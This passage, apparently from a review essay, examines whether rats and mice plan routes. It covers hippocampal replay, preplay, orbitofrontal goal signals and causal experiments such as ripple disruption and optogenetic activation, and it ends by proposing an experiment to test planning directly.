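Gain is the extra reward the animal would earn on each visit to a place because the update changes what it does there. Need is how often the animal expects to visit that place from where it is now, which is the place's entry in the successor representation.

Suppose a rat unexpectedly finds food worth 10 at the top of the right-hand corridor. At the square below, it has so far gone up half the time and turned back, which earns nothing, the other half. Updating the value of "up" makes it always go up, which raises its reward per visit from 5 to 10, a gain of 5. If the need for that square is 0.6, the update's priority is 5 × 0.6 = 3. At the bend, an update would at first gain nothing, because the next square still has its old value of 0. Once that square has a value, updating the bend becomes worthwhile, and so on, so replay runs backwards from the food.

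Before a run, need is highest just ahead of the rat, so replay tends to run forwards. The theory's simulated agents produced both patterns at about the same times as rats do. They also learned faster than agents that replayed experiences at random.

The theory accounts well for the sequences towards home, since both the goal and the path to it have high priority. It can also explain replay of a feared place, because learning that a path is bad changes the rat's choice. Its prediction for the hungry and thirsty rats is less clear. A thirsty rat already chooses water, so it gains little from replaying the water side. But the rat also expects to visit the food side less, so it has less need to replay that side.

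The eight-arm results fit worst. When a goal stops giving reward, replaying it has a high gain because the rat should now go elsewhere. That gain should disappear once the rat has changed its behaviour, but replay of the old goal continued through two more goals, even though that arm gave no more reward that day.

The theory specifies which memories would be best to replay, but it also leaves open how a brain could find them, since calculating the gain requires knowing the result of the update in advance.

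If the theory is right, replay can support planning without being part of it. An animal can use replay to update its action values after a reward, then later follow those values. Its choice would then be a learned association, even though the animal learned it partly from imagined experience. *Prioritized experience replays on a hippocampal predictive map for learning* reports that rats replayed an efficient path before they began to use it. They may have planned the path or gradually learned to take it through replay.

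*Exploring replay* (2025) extends this kind of model to an agent that doesn't know whether certain barriers are there. The agent replays a closed-off corridor that it has never entered, because finding a way through would be valuable. The replay updates apply to what the agent would know after finding the first barrier open, not to what it knows now. A decoder based on an animal's current knowledge would probably miss such replay, so failing to decode a future path is weak evidence that the animal isn't considering one.

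### Sequences that exist before the experience

Preplay is a different and more disputed claim. Dragoi and Tonegawa (2010), in *Preplay of future place cell sequences by hippocampal cellular assemblies*, reported that when rats ran on a new track, their cells often fired in an order that had already appeared while the rats rested or slept beforehand. Dragoi and Tonegawa (2013) later found that different sets of sequences matched different new tracks. They proposed that the hippocampus has a large stock of sequences and that a new experience selects some of them.

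The dispute over preplay is largely about how many matches to expect by chance. Four cells can fire in 24 orders, and two of those, forwards and backwards, match a track perfectly, so about 8% of random events would look like a perfect match. Researchers estimate the chance level by shuffling the data, for example by swapping the cells' identities. But some cells fire much more than others, and some tend to fire together whatever the rat is doing. A shuffle that destroys these patterns can make ordinary activity look like a sequence for a particular track. At least one group has looked for preplay before rats' first run on a new track and found none.

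*Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space* (2015) describes preplay that depended on a goal. Rats could see two arms of a maze but not enter them, and the experimenters then put food in one. During the next rest, cells fired in sequences that matched the rats' later runs along the arm with food, but not those along the other arm. The paper's reviewers pointed out that this conflicts with the earlier reports, in which preplay occurred without such a cue. They also noted that the sequences ran backwards as often as forwards, although one might expect a rat constructing a path to the food to favour the forward direction.

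More recently, *Generative emergence of non-local representations in the hippocampus* (2025) reported sequences matching a new detour before, during and after rats experienced it. During rest, sequences generally stayed within one straight section of the maze and did not cross its corners. If rats assemble whole routes from such pieces, they must join the pieces in some other way.

Even if preplay is real, it is not necessarily planning. A rat that has never encountered a track cannot be choosing a path along it. The sequence comes to represent the track only later, when the cells acquire place fields there. Dragoi suggested a different benefit in an account published by RIKEN, the Japanese research institute. He said new information should stabilise faster if it can use the network's existing organisation. The case of the arm with visible food is a better candidate for planning, because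 the rats knew that the arm and the food were there.

### Signals for the destination

An animal might represent its goal directly instead of representing the future as a sequence of places, but in recordings it is easy to confuse a goal with the route to it. In *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations*, researchers recorded from six rats at the start of a maze with four routes, two of which led to the same goal. The firing of a group of cells, about eleven on average, was enough to predict where a rat would go. But the firing differed as clearly between the two routes to the shared goal as between routes to different goals, so it predicted the destination only because each route led to a single goal.

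*Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats* describes rats that waited in a start box before going to one of three sand wells. Of the cells active in the box, 64% also represented paths the rats took on the way out. In one trial, the cells active several seconds before the rat left corresponded to the correct well and the path to it.

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also carries information about upcoming choices. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, more than a third of rats' hippocampal cells and over a fifth of their prefrontal cells fired differently on left and right trips. Researchers could decode the coming choice from either region while the rat was still on the stretch shared by both trips. However, the correct choice in this memory task depended on where the rat had just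 been, so part of the signal may have been a memory of the last trip.

The cells that encode a choice can also change as the animal acts on it. In *Rhythmic coordination and ensemble dynamics in the hippocampal-prefrontal network*, rats used an odour to decide which way to turn. A decoder trained on activity during sniffing could still predict the choice in the first fifth of the track, but not beyond it. Decoders trained on activity from later sections could predict it along the whole track. Using only the first decoder could have given the false impression that the rats had abandoned their plan.

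The hippocampus may supply several options while the prefrontal cortex helps select one. In one experiment, hippocampal replay before a choice did not predict which way a rat would go, but activity in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex was better coordinated when the replayed path was the one the rat then took. This division of roles would also explain why replay content alone predicts the next move so poorly.

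The clearest signals for a destination come from the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes. Before a rat sets off, cells there indicate where it will go, even when it is about to go to the wrong place. A cell that only marked the location of the reward would still indicate the right place. These errors are stronger evidence than accurate decoding on correct trials, because they separate the rat's goal from the one the experimenters set. They still don't show that the signal causes the choice, since the cells might only reflect a decision made elsewhere.

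### Networks that produce replay

Computer models show that a simple network can produce sequences towards a goal without storing complete paths. In *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory*, a network of simulated place cells has a memory of the goal and connections that represent a map. Activity starts at the animal's location and moves towards the goal, sometimes along a path the animal has never taken.

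*A computational model of learning flexible navigation in a maze* adds walls. After a virtual rat explores the changed maze, the connections between its place cells reflect the new layout, and replay follows the detours. Replay also strengthens the connections from place cells to simulated neurons that signal value. The virtual rat reached the goal in every test. Replay found the detour, but the rat then used the stored values to guide its movements, much as in the gain-and-need theory.

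*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, by Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, describes a model in which planning happens closer to the moment of choice. A recurrent network representing the prefrontal cortex controls when to act and when to plan. It plans by simulating sequences of moves, the model's counterpart to replay. Planning takes time, so it is worthwhile only if it improves later actions enough to make up for the delay. The network draws the simulated moves from its own learned habits, so planning and learned association work together in this model.

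*Constructing future behavior in the hippocampal formation through composition and replay* (2025) proposes that replay also builds the map itself. In recordings from rats, place cells changed their firing exactly where they had fired during replay. In a four-room maze where experimenters locked some doors partway through, new place fields appeared at a recently locked door after replay there.

The last two models imply different effects of altering a single replay just before a choice. In the recurrent network, an imagined path feeds back into the part that selects the next action, so a different path could change that action at once. If replay mainly builds the map, altering it should change how the cells later fire at the replayed place, but the rat might still make the same choice.

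## Interventions on memory and goal signals in animal brains

Neuroscientists can silence the hippocampus, interrupt or lengthen its ripples, and make chosen cells fire, but they cannot yet rewrite a single replay just before a rat makes a choice. Silencing a signal can show that an animal needs it, and producing it artificially can show that it is enough to change behaviour. To show that the signal's content steers a choice, an experimenter has to replace the place it represents with another and find that the animal's actions change to match. The hippocampus also stores memories, so each result may only mean that the animal forgot something or remembered something else.

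### Silencing whole regions

Rats can learn a version of the two-step task in which they poke their noses into ports to earn water. According to *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry*, researchers used the drug muscimol to temporarily silence neurons in the upper part of the hippocampus in rats doing such a task. The rats' choices then showed less of the planner's pattern. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex had the same effect.

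The rats therefore needed both regions for something in the task, but not necessarily for planning. They train for a long time, and in the version that *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* describes, the links between ports never change for a given rat. Under those conditions, the choices of Akam and colleagues' latent-state agent can look like planning. Such an agent relies on a running estimate of which side is currently giving rewards, and muscimol may have disrupted that estimate. Even a true planner would lose its usual pattern of choices if it could no longer remember recent rewards. The orbitofrontal result has a similar weakness. If value signals there drive learning and not choice, the rats may have kept planning while the region was silenced, but with values they had failed to update.

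Rats seem able to find new paths to a fixed goal without the hippocampus. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* tested 28 rats on a task modelled on Pfeiffer and Foster's, in which rats return to a home location from unpredictable places. Each rat ran both with muscimol, to silence the hippocampus, and with a harmless fluid. The drug did not make the paths home substantially longer, so replay of the way home can't be essential for taking a new path there. However, the rats had already had eight training sessions, and other brain regions may have learned where home was.

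Lee, Cho and Jo (2026), in *The medial prefrontal cortex is required for prospective navigation*, had rats swim to a platform that moved around a circle by the same angle on every trial. They damaged either the medial prefrontal cortex or the neighbouring anterior cingulate cortex, and concluded that rats need the medial prefrontal cortex to head for the platform's next position. A rat that remembered only the last position would swim to the wrong place. But a rat could also find the platform by learning to swim a little further round than last time, without comparing routes.

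### Interrupting and prolonging ripples

Most replay occurs during ripples, so interrupting them is a more selective intervention than silencing the hippocampus for a whole session. In *Awake Hippocampal Sharp-Wave Ripples Support Spatial Memory*, Jadhav, Kemere and colleagues (2012) interrupted ripples while rats learned a W-shaped maze. The rats earned food by visiting the arms in the order centre, left, centre, right. On inbound trips, from either outer arm, the correct choice was always the centre. On outbound trips, it was the outer arm opposite the one the rat had last visited.

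When the equipment detected a ripple, it sent an electrical pulse into the fibres that connect the two halves of the hippocampus. The pulse ended the ripple within 25 milliseconds of the ripple's start and silenced the recorded cells for about a tenth of a second. Six rats received these pulses over eight days. Four control rats received the same pulses 150 to 200 milliseconds after each detection, which left the activity during the ripple intact. Another four control rats had no implants.

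All six rats with interrupted ripples learned the outbound rule more slowly than any of the other eight, and all six did worse on the last two days. A
 split this complete would occur by chance less than 0.07% of the time. The six rats did as well as the others on inbound trips. Their place fields were as stable as those of the control rats, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.81 between the two runs of a day, so the interruptions had not damaged their map of the maze.

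Activity during ripples was therefore necessary for normal outbound performance. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that replay supplies information about both past locations and future options, but information about past locations would be enough to explain the result, because only outbound trips require a rat to remember which outer arm it came from. Three control rats also got worse when the team began to interrupt their ripples after day eight, so the problem was probably not confined to learning the rule, though these rats may also have forgotten their last trip.

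The experiment also can't show whether the content of a replay matters. Jadhav and colleagues explain that each pulse makes large groups of cells throughout both halves of the hippocampus fire together before they fall silent. This happens whether the rat was replaying the left arm, the right arm or neither.

Ripples matter for learning even when there is no route to plan. *Disrupting neural activity related to awake-state sharp wave-ripple complexes prevents hippocampal learning* (Nokia, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2012) reports that rabbits trained to blink at a signal learned especially poorly if a bright light followed their ripples between trials. In *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* (2026), interrupting ripples while four rats slept or rested after learning impaired their ability to learn new associations quickly.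 The rats had no choice to make during the interruptions, so this result also suggests that ripples support memory.

Interrupting ripples also does not always impair performance. *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* (Deceuninck, Kloosterman and de la Prida, 2024) found no effect in tasks where rats repeatedly had to learn new locations. Some replay may have survived the interruptions, since *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* (2025) reports that replay can occur without a ripple to trigger the interrupting pulse. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that rats do not need replay.

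Another group lengthened ripples instead of cutting them short. They had noticed that ripples lasting more than a tenth of a second were more common in tasks that required memory, and more common before correct choices than before errors. They used optogenetics, a method that makes neurons sensitive to light, to activate hippocampal cells for an extra tenth of a second whenever a ripple began. This roughly doubled the ripple's length. In control sessions, they delivered the same light 0.4 to 1 second after the ripple, or gave none.

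With longer ripples, rats made more correct outbound choices in a similar maze and reached 80% correct sooner, but their inbound choices did not improve. The added activity came mostly from cells that had been silent in the first part of the ripple. Many of these cells had place fields in the side arms, where the rat would go next. Cells with place fields in the same side arm also tended to fire together across the natural and added parts of the ripple. The light therefore seems to have let the hippocampus continue a sequence it had already begun.

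This is evidence that extra ripple activity is enough to improve choices. But the improvement could come from a better memory of the last trip, and the experimenters did not choose which arm the added activity represented. If they had extended some ripples towards the left arm and others towards the right, and the rats had gone to the matching arm, that would have shown that the content of the ripples steered the choice.

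### Activating the cells for a chosen place

In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (2020), Robinson, Descamps and colleagues chose which place cells to activate. Their mice ran along a two-metre virtual track and earned sugar water by stopping and licking in a reward zone that began at 160 centimetres. More than ten licks elsewhere ended the trial. The team first recorded about 600 cells per session to find those that fired when the mouse was in the reward zone or near the start of the track. They then used light to activate one of these two groups for one second whenever the mouse reached 105 centimetres.

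Activating reward-zone cells made the mice lick more at that point, as if they had already reached the reward zone. About 15 of these cells responded in an average session, and the effect was larger in sessions where more of them responded. Activating start-zone cells did not increase licking. Neither did activating cells that were not place cells, even though more of those responded, so general excitement of the hippocampus can't explain the result.

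When the team activated start-zone cells, mice spent more time beyond the reward zone, whereas activating reward-zone cells reduced the time they spent there. Robinson and colleagues suggest that some mice were tracking how far they had run, and that activating the start-zone cells set this estimate back, so the mice expected the reward zone to come later than it did.

Activating a few place cells was enough to change behaviour, and the change depended on which place the cells represented. This is the best evidence here that what the hippocampus represents affects action, but the activated cells apparently represented the mouse's present location, not a future one. A learned association can explain the licking, and Robinson and colleagues describe the effect as retrieval of a learned behaviour. Similarly, if an experimenter caused the maze agent with the table to register the wrong square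 as its location, it would make the move stored for that square.

### Disturbing the signal for a destination

Basu, Gebauer and colleagues (2021), in *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals*, tested whether rats use the orbitofrontal signal for their next destination by disturbing it in three rats. The rats ran along a two-metre track with ten water wells and had to alternate between two of them. After at least six correct choices in a row, the reward moved to a new pair of wells.

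Pulses of light made orbitofrontal cells fire at times the experimenters set, without affecting the rats' movement. Pulses lasting 40 seconds immediately increased the rats' errors, and the effect faded gradually after the pulses stopped. The team then shortened the pulses to six seconds and started them either when the rat set off or when it began to lick at a well. Pulses at the start of a journey caused more errors on that journey than pulses during licking caused on the next one.

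This comparison serves the same purpose as the position control in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where adding "green" worked only at the line break. The disturbance did the most harm at about the time the goal signal forms, so rats apparently need normal orbitofrontal activity then to reach the right well. The rats had largely recovered by the next trial, which suggests that they still remembered the two goals, though they may have failed to retrieve that memory for one journey.

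The pulses did not represent any particular well, so the experiment does not show that the signal's content determines the rat's destination. To show that, Basu and colleagues would have had to produce the pattern for a chosen well and see the rat go there. Even that result would reveal little about planning, because on a straight track a rat only has to pick a direction and know when to stop.

### Rats that control their own place codes

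Rats can also produce the code for a distant place on demand. In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface*, Lai, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) first had rats run to goals in a virtual arena and trained a decoder to read their location from hippocampal activity. They then disconnected the treadmill from the virtual world, so the rats could reach a goal only by producing activity that the decoder read as the right location.

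In one task, this activity moved the rat through the arena. Trials took 15.1 seconds on average, versus 6.9 seconds for running, and part of the difference came from delays in the software. Simulated trials took much longer when the team reassigned the recorded activity to the wrong cells or compared the rats' paths with randomly chosen goals. In 10 of 161 trials, the rats reached the goal without moving the treadmill. In a second task, rats stayed at the centre of the arena and moved an object to the goal, then held it there for several seconds. Three rats learned these tasks within a few sessions, and a fourth could do neither.

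These results show that rats can select and sustain a representation of a place where they are not, and switch to another when the goal moves. They don't show that rats normally use such representations to choose where to go, because the experimenters built the link between the place code and the movement. A rat could also have reached the goal just by recalling it, without working out a route, because the software moved the rat towards whatever location it decoded. The activity also differed from replay. It lasted for seconds, and removing the bursts in which replay usually occurs did not affect performance in the object task.

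Newer experiments give researchers more control over the content of hippocampal activity but still do not link that content to a choice of route. In *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback* (2025), rats earned rewards for representing a place the experimenters had chosen, although no cue marked it, and they adapted when the target changed. Their hippocampal activity usually represented the target directly, without first representing a path to it. The experiment separated memory retrieval from action, so it can't show what the retrieved place would have made the rats do. *Neurofeedback training can modulate task-relevant memory replay rate in rats* (2024) reports that training can change how often replay occurs without altering its content.

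### A new destination and a new route

Nobody appears to have replaced one planned destination with another in an animal's brain and then watched the animal put together a route to the new one. Blocking the replay of one path while leaving others intact would be a useful step towards this, but the experiments that interrupt ripples do so when a ripple starts, regardless of the path it represents.

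Researchers routinely make such a replacement in artificial networks. They can record every unit, change only the ones they choose, then restore the original state and run the same moment again with a different target. Mini and colleagues redirected a maze network by changing a single activation. Robinson and colleagues could observe only a small part of the mouse's brain, and their interventions changed it. After several trials, mice began to slow down before reaching the point where stimulation of reward-zone cells would start. Later, many place cells had shifted their fields, including cells the team had not targeted, and the mice licked less in the real reward zone. A second trial in an animal therefore tests a slightly different brain, a problem that edits do not cause in a network with fixed weights.

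The orbitofrontal cortex may be the best place to try the experiment, although its cells change their firing throughout a journey to a goal. The activity for different goals still remains distinct. Basu and colleagues found that a simple model could predict much of the later activity from the pattern when the rat set off. If the starting pattern also causes that later activity, experimenters might need to set only the starting pattern.

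The test could use an arena with movable barriers, like Widloski and Foster's. The experimenters would arrange the barriers so that the only route to well B begins by leading away from it, and choose a starting point from which the rat has never travelled to B in that layout. Just before the rat leaves for well A, they would produce the pattern of neural activity that normally precedes a journey to B. A rat with only a learned attraction to B would head straight for it and meet a barrier, while one with a stored route would follow a path that no longer works. A rat that plans would take the detour at once. Memory alone could not explain the detour, because being reminded of B would not give the rat a route it had never taken.
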